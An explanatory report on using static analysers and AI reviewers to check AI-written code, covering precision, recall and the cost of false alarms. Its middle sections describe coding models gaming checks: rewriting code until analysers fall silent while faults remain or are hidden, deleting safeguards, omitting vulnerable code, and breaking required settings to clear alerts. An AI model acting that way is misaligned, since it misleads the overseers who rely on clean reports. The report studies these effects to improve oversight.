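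Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure, and the reviewers classified 61%. But Semgrep's precision and recall imply that it was wrong about more than a third of the samples. The totals were close because its missed faults and false alarms happened to be about equal in number, so a study that reported only Semgrep's total would have looked accurate.

Both tools would probably have lower precision on everyday code, where far fewer than 39% of functions have a given weakness. The figures imply false positive rates of about 11% for CodeQL and 32% for Semgrep. If one function in 20 were vulnerable and these rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 14% for CodeQL and 8% for Semgrep. But the false positive rates might also fall, since much everyday code does nothing related to security and gives the tools little to warn about.

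In one sample that both tools passed, the code checks that a link leads to a trusted website before sending the visitor there. An attacker can get past the check by putting the trusted name before an @ sign and a hostile address after it. GPT-4o had often offered this code as secure, so it had also missed the problem when criticising its own work. It fixed the code once the researchers mentioned the type of attack.

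Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found even lower recall on code from Mistral-7B, a small model given extra training to write secure code. Their published counts cover a much smaller set of 42 code samples, half of them vulnerable.

| Checker | Vulnerable samples flagged | Sound samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
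| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The three static analysers missed more than half of the vulnerable samples. The two language models missed almost none, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Qwen flagged one program for leaking secrets into its log, although the program kept no log. The extra training may have removed the faults that analysers find most easily, in which case the analysers would do better on ordinary AI-written code.

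Whether an analyser has missed anything can also be debatable. In another example, the task was to run a user-supplied script and record the result. The AI-written code ran the script without checking it for malicious commands. Dai and colleagues count this as a vulnerability that CodeQL missed, but the task required running the user's script.

The choice of analyser can affect the results more than the code does. In a larger test by Dai and colleagues, CodeQL reported no problems in 99% of the solutions from a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained for security. Bandit reported none in 75% of the same solutions, and Bearer none in 65%.

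CodeQL sometimes reports nothing because it has no rule for a weakness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven AI tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 Python tasks meant to provoke 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six of the types, and it had no rule for three of those six. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for the six instead, but its accuracy as a checker is uncertain.

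None of these studies shows whether analysers do worse on AI-written code than on human-written code. To find out, researchers would have to run the same analyser on human and AI solutions to the same tasks, and have people check both. OpenAI's test comes closer, since its reviewer found a smaller share of the faults in Codex-written code than in human-written code, but that reviewer was an AI, not a static analyser. Firouzi and Ghafari's study found recall of 34% and 54%, which is higher than in most studies of real bugs in human-written code, but analysers generally do better on artificial tasks like these.

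### A newer model

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. GPT-3.5's code dates from 2023, GPT-4o has long had successors, and the largest model in VulBench-CPP has 70 billion parameters. The choice of model affects the results. When Improta and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B redo 1,000 of GPT-3.5's Python functions, Pylint reported more defects in the new versions, while Semgrep flagged fewer of them as vulnerable.

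They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The analysers reported 933 defects in Claude's code and 947 in the human code, and the types of defect were similar. Claude's code was thus largely free of the brevity and repetitive faults found in the older models' code.

Semgrep still flagged more of Claude's functions than human ones for security problems (30.2% against 22.7%). The gap was clearest in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), where Claude's code had 26 findings of command injection and the human code had eight. Claude's C code also still had more findings of race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of events (18 against nine).

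These percentages do not describe Claude's ordinary work, because the researchers picked tasks on which at least two of the older models had several findings of a shared type. A new model with similar faults would do badly on the same tasks. The human versions were not selected this way, so the test probably exaggerates the gap between Claude and people. Semgrep's findings may include false alarms here too, and the researchers did not test whether the code worked.

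The results therefore don't settle how the faults of current frontier models differ from human ones, or how many of those faults existing checkers would miss. Claude Opus 5 has already succeeded Claude Opus 4.8, and in this test Opus 4.8 wrote each function in a single attempt from a short description. A coding agent that can read the whole project, run tests and correct its work may leave a different mix of faults.

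## What happens when AI rewrites code until the checkers are silent?

Most studies of static analysers test them on code that was not written to satisfy the analyser. A coding agent, however, can run an analyser on its own code, change whatever it flags, and repeat until no warnings are left. Human developers also fix what their tools report, but an agent can go through many rounds in minutes, and some of its changes may remove the warning without removing the fault. An analyser's results in those studies may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable a clean report is for the agent's finished code.

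### Why a clean report means less after rewriting

Suppose an analyser examines 1,000 AI-written programs, 300 of which have one security fault each (the figures are invented). It can detect only 150 of these faults, and it raises no false alarms. Of the 850 programs it doesn't flag, 150 are faulty, so a clean report lowers the chance that a program is faulty from 30% to about 18%. An AI system then rewrites the 150 flagged programs until the analyser no longer flags them.

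| | Before rewriting | After, if every rewrite fixes the fault | After, if half the rewrites only hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs that the analyser flags | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty programs with a clean report | 150 | 150 | 225 |
| All programs with a clean report | 850 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a program with a clean report is faulty | 18% | 15% | 22.5% |

Rewriting improves the code in both cases. But every program now has a clean report, so the report no longer helps a team tell the faulty programs from the sound ones. A clean report also becomes less reassuring, as in the last column, if more than 18% of the rewritten programs are still faulty, because 18% of the 850 programs that already had clean reports are faulty.

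### A study with separate tests of security

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared what analysers report about rewritten code with how secure that code is. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash write Python programs for three benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own security oracle, a method of judging whether code is insecure that does not depend on the analysers guiding the rewrites.

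SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. The researchers also used 84 tasks from BaxBench, which attacks running web applications with working exploits. For the 73 tasks in RiskyPy, a language model judges whether an attacker could exploit the program. This is probably the weakest of the three ways to measure security. However, on a set of 50 programs, the model agreed with two human experts 74% and 72% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other (66%).

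The researchers' main method, Steering, runs the analyser Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A second method, Comment, puts the alert in the code as a comment instead. An older method, FDSP, lets the model finish the program and then has it repair the code until the analyser Bandit reports nothing. The researchers also ran FDSP with Semgrep.

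On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, but the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. Even if the models had perfectly repaired every flagged program, more than 94% of the insecure ones would have remained unchanged.

RiskyPy is much more favourable, because it includes only tasks for which an analyser had flagged a model's solution. The four methods and three models gave 12 comparisons with code written without guidance. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. By the oracle's results, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek, and fell in seven. With 73 tasks, the study could have missed small gains, but that isn't the main explanation, given the seven falls.

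The table gives some of the RiskyPy results. Self-Refine is a control in which the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser.

| Model and method | Working | Working, no alerts | Working and secure | Text generated, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no guidance | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek, Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek, FDSP | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
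| DeepSeek, Self-Refine | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no guidance | 82.6% | 19.2% | 34.7% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Steering | 62.6% | 44.3% | 30.6% | 1.2 |

Many of the alerts were false alarms, as in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, so clearing them could not make a program more secure. The judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs as secure. In other cases, the alert disappeared but the program was still insecure, or the model's attempted fix broke the program.

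DeepSeek was much better than Qwen2.5-72B at repairs that required restructuring the code. One Semgrep rule warns about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. DeepSeek produced a working, secure program in 21 of the 33 cases where this rule interrupted it, and Steering broke none. For Qwen2.5-72B, Steering fixed two of 63 and broke 23. Both models gained from a rule that only requires replacing one XML parser with a safer one.

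Steering therefore helped DeepSeek, though the 12-point gain in working, secure programs was far smaller than the 47-point gain in working programs without alerts. Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyser, so much of the improvement came simply from revising the code. The analyser mainly reduced the resources needed for that improvement. On the other benchmarks, Steering gave DeepSeek no significant gain on SecEvalPlus (31.4% to 34.8%) and lowered its result on BaxBench (38.9% to 28.6%).

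### Models that obey a false alarm

A single Semgrep rule explains most of the damage on BaxBench. The benchmark requires each application to listen on the network address 0.0.0.0, so that tests outside its container can reach it. Semgrep flags this setting as a risk. Steering's prompt tells the model to follow a recommendation only if it does not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases in which the rule interrupted them and the unguided application had worked.

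An application that accepts connections only from its own machine passes the analyser, and the exploits cannot reach it, but it doesn't work once deployed. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits broke into fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%. A team that counted only alerts or successful attacks would have seen an improvement.

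Models do not always change code that a checker warns about. Another rule flags programs that fetch web addresses chosen while the program runs, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of these cases.

To prevent damage from false alarms, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before they reach the model, and suggest letting the model justify flagged code instead of changing it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a repair agent that first decides whether a warning needs fixing, whereas earlier repair methods treat every warning as true. Coding agents that run their own code might detect that an application has become unreachable, but Lunghi and colleagues did not test such agents.

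Models seem more sceptical of alarms when they review code than when they write it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions using an analyser's notes, some of which the researchers had falsified. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models usually looked for the safeguard reported missing and found it. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash disputed false alarms in at least 75% of its answers, but disputed false assurances, such as a claim that a missing check was present, in only 39%. False assurances lowered some models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points.

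The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the models behaved differently, but the second result matters when an AI reviewer reads the analyser's output. A clean report is vaguer than the assurances in the experiment, but a reviewer that trusts it in the same way may miss faults that rewriting has hidden. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each claim in a separate step raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved less, and its improvement was not statistically significant.

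### When the same tools give the feedback and the score

An earlier study reported much larger gains. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o revise its solutions to 470 Python tasks for up to ten rounds, using findings from Bandit and the code-quality checker Pylint. The share of insecure programs fell from over 40% to about 13%. But the study counted a program as insecure if Bandit flagged it, and Bandit's findings had also guided the revisions.

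The share of programs that passed their tests rose by about ten percentage points, but the loop also used those tests to choose which revisions to keep and showed GPT-4o the errors from failed tests. The paper names CodeQL as another security check but reports results only from Bandit, Pylint and the tests. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o can satisfy these checks, but not how much more secure the code became.

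One of its examples illustrates the difference. Bandit warned about SQL injection in a function that counts the rows of a table, because the function pasted the table's name into the query. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, the standard defence against injection. The paper counts this as a successful fix, but SQL accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the new function always fails.

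In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) rebuilt this kind of loop and scored it with independent tests. The loop gave each model up to three findings per round from Pylint, Bandit and a third tool, and kept a revision only if it had fewer findings and still passed the visible tests. Each pair in the table shows the result for a single attempt, then for the loop. CWEval and BaxBench count only programs that both work and are secure.

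| Model | Security findings per 1,000 lines | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.4 → 1.2 | 75% → 80% | 59% → 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 → 1.8 | 45% → 53% | 26% → 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 → 1.8 | 49% → 56% | 33% → 38% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.0 → 1.9 | 47% → 53% | 30% → 36% |

Findings fell by 61% to 65% on every model. All eight independent scores rose, though only two rose significantly. The loop probably made the code somewhat more secure, but by much less than the fall in findings suggests. It kept revisions only if they passed the visible tests, which may help explain why it gained on BaxBench, where Steering lost.

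After the loop, gpt-oss-120b had fewer findings than Opus had after one attempt (1.8 against 3.4), but on BaxBench it wrote working, secure programs only about half as often (30% against 59%). Some of that gap arises because Opus is better at writing working code. When Kadam compared single attempts by 13 models, those with fewer findings tended to do better on CWEval and BaxBench. The number of findings was therefore a useful guide to the models' relative security until one of them began revising its code to reduce that number.

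Broken programs can make analysers' results look even better. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) tested several methods for making models write secure code. Analysers passed 65% to 98.5% of the output, but only 3% to 13% was both secure and working. Between 37% and 60% did not work at all, and the analysers were especially likely to pass those programs.

### Safeguards that disappear without a warning

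Repeated rewriting can also create faults that an analyser cannot detect. Most rules look for dangerous code, so a model can delete a check on user input without triggering a warning. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) call this latent security degradation in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. They had models improve programs over several rounds. The degradation appeared in 12.5% of cases without any protection, and in 20.8% when they rejected every revision that added an analyser finding.

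The analyser's blind spot explains why rejecting such revisions did not prevent the losses, but not why the losses became more common. The rejections may have pushed the models towards changes that the analyser cannot detect, or the increase may be chance. A language model assessed the hidden losses, which adds some uncertainty. The rate fell to 2.1% when the system also listed the safeguards in the code and rejected revisions that removed them.

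Deleting code can also produce a clean report. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examined 20 cases involving SafeCoder, a method that trains models to write secure code. In 60% of them, the model had left out the code related to the vulnerability.

Repairs can introduce new weaknesses too. In Blyth and colleagues' study, the revised program had more security findings than before in 5% of rounds. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) found that code added to clean user input often had validation faults of its own. The study counted weaknesses only with CodeQL, so its results leave out any new faults that CodeQL cannot detect.

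### Why one checker should stay out of the loop

Each checker that an AI system uses as feedback becomes less useful as a test of the result. Suppose the team in the invented example has 225 faulty programs left and a second checker that finds half of all faults, independently of the first. If the team runs this checker only at the end, the checker will flag about 112 of them. The team can double that count to estimate that about 225 programs are faulty. People can then repair the flagged programs, leaving about 113 faulty ones.

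The AI system could instead rewrite the code until the second checker is silent too. If half of these rewrites only hide the fault, about 169 faulty programs remain. That is fewer than 225, but both checkers now report nothing, so the team can no longer use them to estimate how many faults are left.

The held-back checker must also differ from those in the loop. Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit have rules for many of the same common patterns, and that the number of alerts from both fell together on RiskyPy. A clean Bandit report is therefore weak evidence that code is secure if a model has already revised it to satisfy Semgrep. Exploits or security tests are better because they check what the program does. Kadam recommends keeping at least one separate measure for each aspect of code quality. OpenAI uses different checkers for training its coding models and for reviewing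 finished code.

GitHub's Copilot agent uses every check in its default stack as feedback before it asks a person to review the change. Unless the team has withheld another check from the agent, that review is the first the agent has not tried to satisfy.

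## How can several checkers be arranged so that each one earns its place?

A team can give its checkers different jobs instead of running them all on the same code and pooling the results. This section compares three such designs.

| Design | What enters | What leaves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with a coordinator | A code change | One merged comment | The coordinator drops a real fault, or no specialist looks for it |
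| Filter | Another checker's findings | The findings the filter accepts | Real faults disappear along with the false alarms |
| Routing by risk | A code change and its source's record | A decision on who reviews it | A dangerous change gets only a light review |

### Specialists with a coordinator

The internet company Cloudflare tried several existing AI review tools and found them too inflexible. It then gave each code change to one language model with a general prompt, but the model made vague suggestions and recommended error handling in functions that already had it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement, in which up to seven AI reviewers read a change at the same time. They cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction files that AI coding agents use.

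Each reviewer has a list of problems to report and another of problems to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. It grades each finding as critical, warning or suggestion.

A coordinator running on a stronger model then merges duplicates, reassesses each finding's severity, and drops those it classifies as speculative or wrong. It can read the source code to resolve uncertain cases. It posts a single comment, and it blocks the change if any finding is critical, but a single warning does not block it.

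This is a union rule followed by a filter. It suits specialists, because a vote would discard most of their findings. But the reviewers' knowledge overlaps even though their instructions differ. The security, performance and code quality reviewers all use the same class of models, and all seven reviewers see the same change and surrounding code. Cloudflare acknowledges that the reviewers struggle with faults that depend on timing and can't confirm whether other systems that rely on the changed code are ready for it.

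Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) a total of 131,246 times. Reviews cost $1.19 each on average, or about $3.25 per merge request. Small changes that don't touch security-related files get only one general reviewer and the coordinator, which costs an average of 20 cents, compared with $1.68 for a full review.

Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass", and they did so 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. This low rate is weak evidence that the findings were right, because most findings never block a change and so need no override. Engineers can also dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix", and they may use the override for an urgent repair or when an AI provider is down. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy" but gives no figures for precision or recall.

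The company does publish the number of findings from each reviewer:

| Reviewer | Findings | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Engineering rules | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| Agent instruction files | 6,878 | 0.3% |
| Releases | 745 | 2.6% |

By these counts, the code quality reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, although the text says the security reviewer did. The counts don't show which reviewers are worth running. The release reviewer could be worth running if one of its 19 critical findings prevented an outage, while many of the code quality findings could be false alarms. Some may be repeats, because the system reports an unfixed problem again each time it reviews the change.

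### A filter for static analysis warnings

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested AI agents as filters on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs. Of these, 1,415 have a security fault and 1,325 are sound. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Joern, and counted a program as flagged if any of the four flagged it. Under this rule, 1,303 of the sound programs (98.3%) were flagged.

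Voting would have helped only partly, because CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube shared false alarms on at least 710 sound programs. One sound program stores a visitor's text and a fixed text under different labels, then retrieves the fixed text and uses it in a command. CodeQL and Semgrep both warn of command injection because they don't track which label holds which text.

The best filter, Claude Sonnet 4 running in the SWE-agent framework, cut the share of sound programs flagged to 6.3%, or about 83 programs. When Xiong and Zhang gave it the faulty programs, it dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real faults it assessed (22%). It therefore dismissed one real fault for about every four false alarms it removed.

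That ratio depends on the mix of programs, about half of which were faulty. If only 100 of 1,000 findings were real, a filter with the same rates would remove about 843 of the 900 false alarms and 22 of the 100 real faults, raising precision from 10% to about 58%.

The filter wrongly dismissed real faults mostly in a few categories. It dismissed only seven of 686 real faults for four kinds of injection and cross-site scripting, but 77% of the weak encryption faults and 85% of the weak hashing faults. To judge an injection, the agent can follow the data to see whether an attacker controls it. Judging encryption requires knowledge of which methods are too weak, and the agent often dismissed these findings as mere advice on good practice. A team could let such a filter dismiss injection warnings but send encryption warnings to a person.

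The researchers also tested filters on two samples of 50 CodeQL warnings from real projects. Some runs did not finish. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Code | Filter | False alarms dismissed | Real findings dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Java | Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| Java | DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
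| C and C++ | Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

The paper's summary highlights that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms in the Java sample. The filter using GPT-5 reached that rate, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real findings. The samples are small and all three models have successors, so the exact rates matter less than the need to measure both the false alarms a filter catches and the real findings it dismisses.

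The agents' advantage came from investigating step by step. In the C and C++ test, the full agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms. The same model dismissed only eight when a single prompt gave it all the files the agent had opened. The best filter cost about 15 cents per case on the OWASP programs, much less than the 10 to 20 minutes of paid time that developers at Tencent spent checking a warning. The team must also pay someone to check a regular sample of the dismissed findings, because otherwise nobody will notice which real faults the filter removes.

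### Routing changes by risk

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that uses checkers to decide which code changes need a human reviewer. Meta built it in response to a growing review load. The number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

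For most AI-written changes, RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude open-source code, code subject to financial reporting law, and anything that needs an additional review. A statistical model then predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and typically only the safest 20% or 50% of changes continue. Finally, a language model reads the change and approves it only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes wait for a set time, and a person can still reject them during that period. A change that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer.

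RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the reversal rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

This difference is partly due to which changes the system selects. Meta's main AI tool for routine changes qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days with its current instructions. Many eligible changes only tidy code or add tests, and would rarely cause an incident even if nobody reviewed them.

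The paper's description of the risk score gives an idea of how large this effect can be. In its example, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, which makes their incident rate

(0.4 / 0.9) / (0.6 / 0.1) = 0.074

times the rate for the flagged changes, or about one fourteenth. A company could achieve that ratio by merging the 90% without any review. The ratio of one fiftieth therefore can't tell us how much the AI reviewer contributes.

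Meta could measure how much human review contributes by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing incident rates. Adams and colleagues did not assign changes at random, and they acknowledge that other differences may have influenced the results. They report that experts examined all the incidents and apparently found none that a human reviewer would have caught. This finding is more direct evidence for RADAR than the incident ratio is, but it depends on the experts' judgement after the fact.

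Routing can also let the same mistake through many times, because an AI tool that follows the same instructions on thousands of files may repeat an error that the risk score and the AI reviewer both miss. Meta limits each set of instructions to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. A clean 60-day record is less reassuring if the underlying model has changed since.

### Does the mathematics favour more checkers?

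In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) argues generally for combining specialists. The paper's system, CodeX-Verify, has four agents that check correctness, security, performance and style. The agents use fixed rules, so they are static analysers.

The argument concerns mutual information, which measures how much the agents' reports reduce uncertainty about whether code is faulty. If *B* is whether the code has a bug and *A* is what the agents report, then

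*I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*B*) − *H*(*B* | *A*),

where *H*(*B*) is the uncertainty before seeing the reports and *H*(*B* | *A*) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Rajan claims that several informative agents together give more information than any one of them, and that each added agent contributes less than the one before.

An added report can never reduce the information, because a reader could ignore it. The claim of diminishing returns needs a stronger assumption than the paper's, which is that any two agents' reports are independent once we know whether the code is faulty. Suppose two agents flag code by tossing coins, and a third chooses its answer so that the total number of flags is odd when the code is faulty and even otherwise. Any two of these reports meet the assumption and give no information about whether the code is faulty, but all three together give the answer, so the third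 report adds the most. The proof works if all the reports are jointly independent once we know whether the code is faulty. Rajan measured low correlations between the agents' scores (0.05 to 0.25) but acknowledges that he could not verify independence.

Even a correct proof would not show that a larger stack leads to better decisions. In the earlier three-checker example, a single checker's flag raises the chance that a change is faulty from 10% to 36%, but if a missed fault and a false alarm are equally harmful, the team should still accept the change. The theorem also doesn't account for the time people spend checking false alarms.

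The paper's own experiment shows the difference between information and accuracy. Rajan tested all 15 combinations of the agents on 29 code samples and reports that average accuracy rose from 32.8% with one agent to 72.4% with four. The gains were 14.9, 13.5 and 11.2 percentage points, which he takes as confirmation of diminishing returns. But the correctness agent is in only one of the four single-agent tests and in a growing share of the larger combinations. Separating the combinations with and without it gives a different picture:

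| Number of agents | Average accuracy | With the correctness agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 75.9% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 73.6% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.4% | – |

Adding other agents to the correctness agent lowered accuracy slightly on average. The best pair, correctness and performance, scored 79.3%, which is only one more correct answer out of 29 than the correctness agent got alone. Since 24 of the 29 samples were faulty, a program that flagged every sample would have scored 82.8%, better than any combination of agents.

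On the full set of 99 samples, the four agents caught 54 of 71 faulty samples and wrongly flagged 14 of 28 sound ones, a false positive rate of 50%. Precision was 79%, but only because most samples were faulty. If one change in ten were faulty and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, precision would be about 14%. Most false alarms concerned missing error handling or weak handling of unusual cases, which some teams would want to know about. The experiment gives no evidence that four agents are better than one.

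### How to test an added checker

A team can measure what a new checker adds to its stack by running it silently for a few weeks. The checker reviews the same changes as the others, but neither developers nor coding agents see its findings, so they can't alter the code in response.

The team then sets aside any finding that the existing checkers also made. People label a random sample of the remaining findings as real or false, preferably without knowing which checker made each one. AI judges are a poor substitute because they disagree widely about the same findings.

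Suppose a new checker makes 600 findings in a month, 200 of which the stack had already reported (the figures are invented). The team labels 100 of the 400 new findings, and 20 are real. The checker has therefore found about 80 new faults, though with a sample of this size the number could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 116. Adapting OpenAI's value formula to the whole month,

net value = new real faults × time saved per fault − new findings × time to check one − harm from false alarms − running cost.

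If each finding takes ten minutes to check, all 400 take about 67 hours. Without the last two terms, the result depends on how serious the faults are.

| Time saved per real fault | Total time saved | Checking time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 160 hours | 67 hours | +93 hours |
| 50 minutes | 67 hours | 67 hours | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 40 hours | 67 hours | −27 hours |

The checker is worth adding at two hours per fault even if it found only 53 new faults, but not at 30 minutes per fault, even if it found 116. In that case, the team could still keep it for serious faults and switch off its minor findings if the labels show that its severity ratings are reliable.

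A fair comparison also includes cheaper alternatives. The team can run its existing AI reviewer a second time on the same changes, or ask it for more findings, and label those results the same way. In the SWR-Bench experiment, merging repeated reviews by one model doubled recall. A new product should therefore do better than a repeat run to justify its cost.

The same test can show whether an existing checker is still useful. The team counts the real faults that only that checker reported. If several checkers each found few such faults, the team should remove one and measure again, because two checkers may each look unnecessary only because they report the same faults.

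None of this reveals faults that every checker misses. To estimate those, the team can put known faults into a private copy of its code and see how many the stack finds. Suppose the existing checkers find 20 of 50 seeded faults, and the new one finds five of the other 30. Adding it would raise recall from 40% to 50%. If the existing checkers have also found 120 confirmed faults in the team's ordinary code, the total is probably about

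120 / 0.4 = 300,

and about 180 remain. With only 50 seeds, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 220 to 435.

The estimate assumes that the seeded faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Artificial faults are often too easy, as the large gap between Infer's results on artificial and real bugs suggests. Faults from the team's own history, including its coding agents' mistakes, are a better choice. Unlike capture-recapture, seeding can expose a shared blind spot, but only if the team thinks to seed that kind of fault. Teams can test a filter in the same way by giving it findings they know to be real, as Xiong and Zhang did.

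The team needs to repeat these tests when a model or the code changes substantially. It should also keep at least one checker out of the coding agent's feedback loop.

### When people can't keep up

A checker that passes this test can still be useless if nobody has time to act on its findings. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use AI models to search important software for security flaws. The project mostly covers existing code rather than new AI-written changes, but it illustrates the problem because finding faults has become much faster than fixing them.

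VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counts 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic's public ledger lists 7,349 of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 |
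| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of 5,087 disclosed flaws as patched, or 12%, on a separate dashboard with the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) calls VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified and notes that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own software.

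Even by the higher count, the backlog is large. If maintainers patched all 629 flaws in the project's first seven months, they fixed about 90 a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. Findings also lose value over time. VulnCheck attributes the rise in duplicates to other people finding and fixing the same flaws first.

Checking findings is a bottleneck too. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October. The company now offers to send unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which moves the checking to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainer of the widely used program curl had published 34 reports, of which he had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and still had to assess nine. Anthropic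 gives a true positive rate of 94.2% for its project as a whole. The curl results cover only one well-tested program, so they can't show that this figure is wrong, but they show how much checking a maintainer may face.

Human attention is also limited in ordinary code review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged AI-written pull requests in their GitHub sample had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the share for human-written pull requests. So AI-written changes now compete for reviewers' time much as other changes do.

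When a team has no time to check more findings, adding a checker can reduce the number of faults it fixes. Suppose a team can check 100 findings a week, and its existing checkers produce exactly 100, of which 30 are real. A new checker adds 50 findings, ten of them real. If the team picks 100 of the 150 at random, it will find about 27 real faults instead of 30. To avoid this, the team has to rank the findings by expected value and read only the top 100. The new checker is then worth adding only if some of its findings are worth more than the ones they displace.
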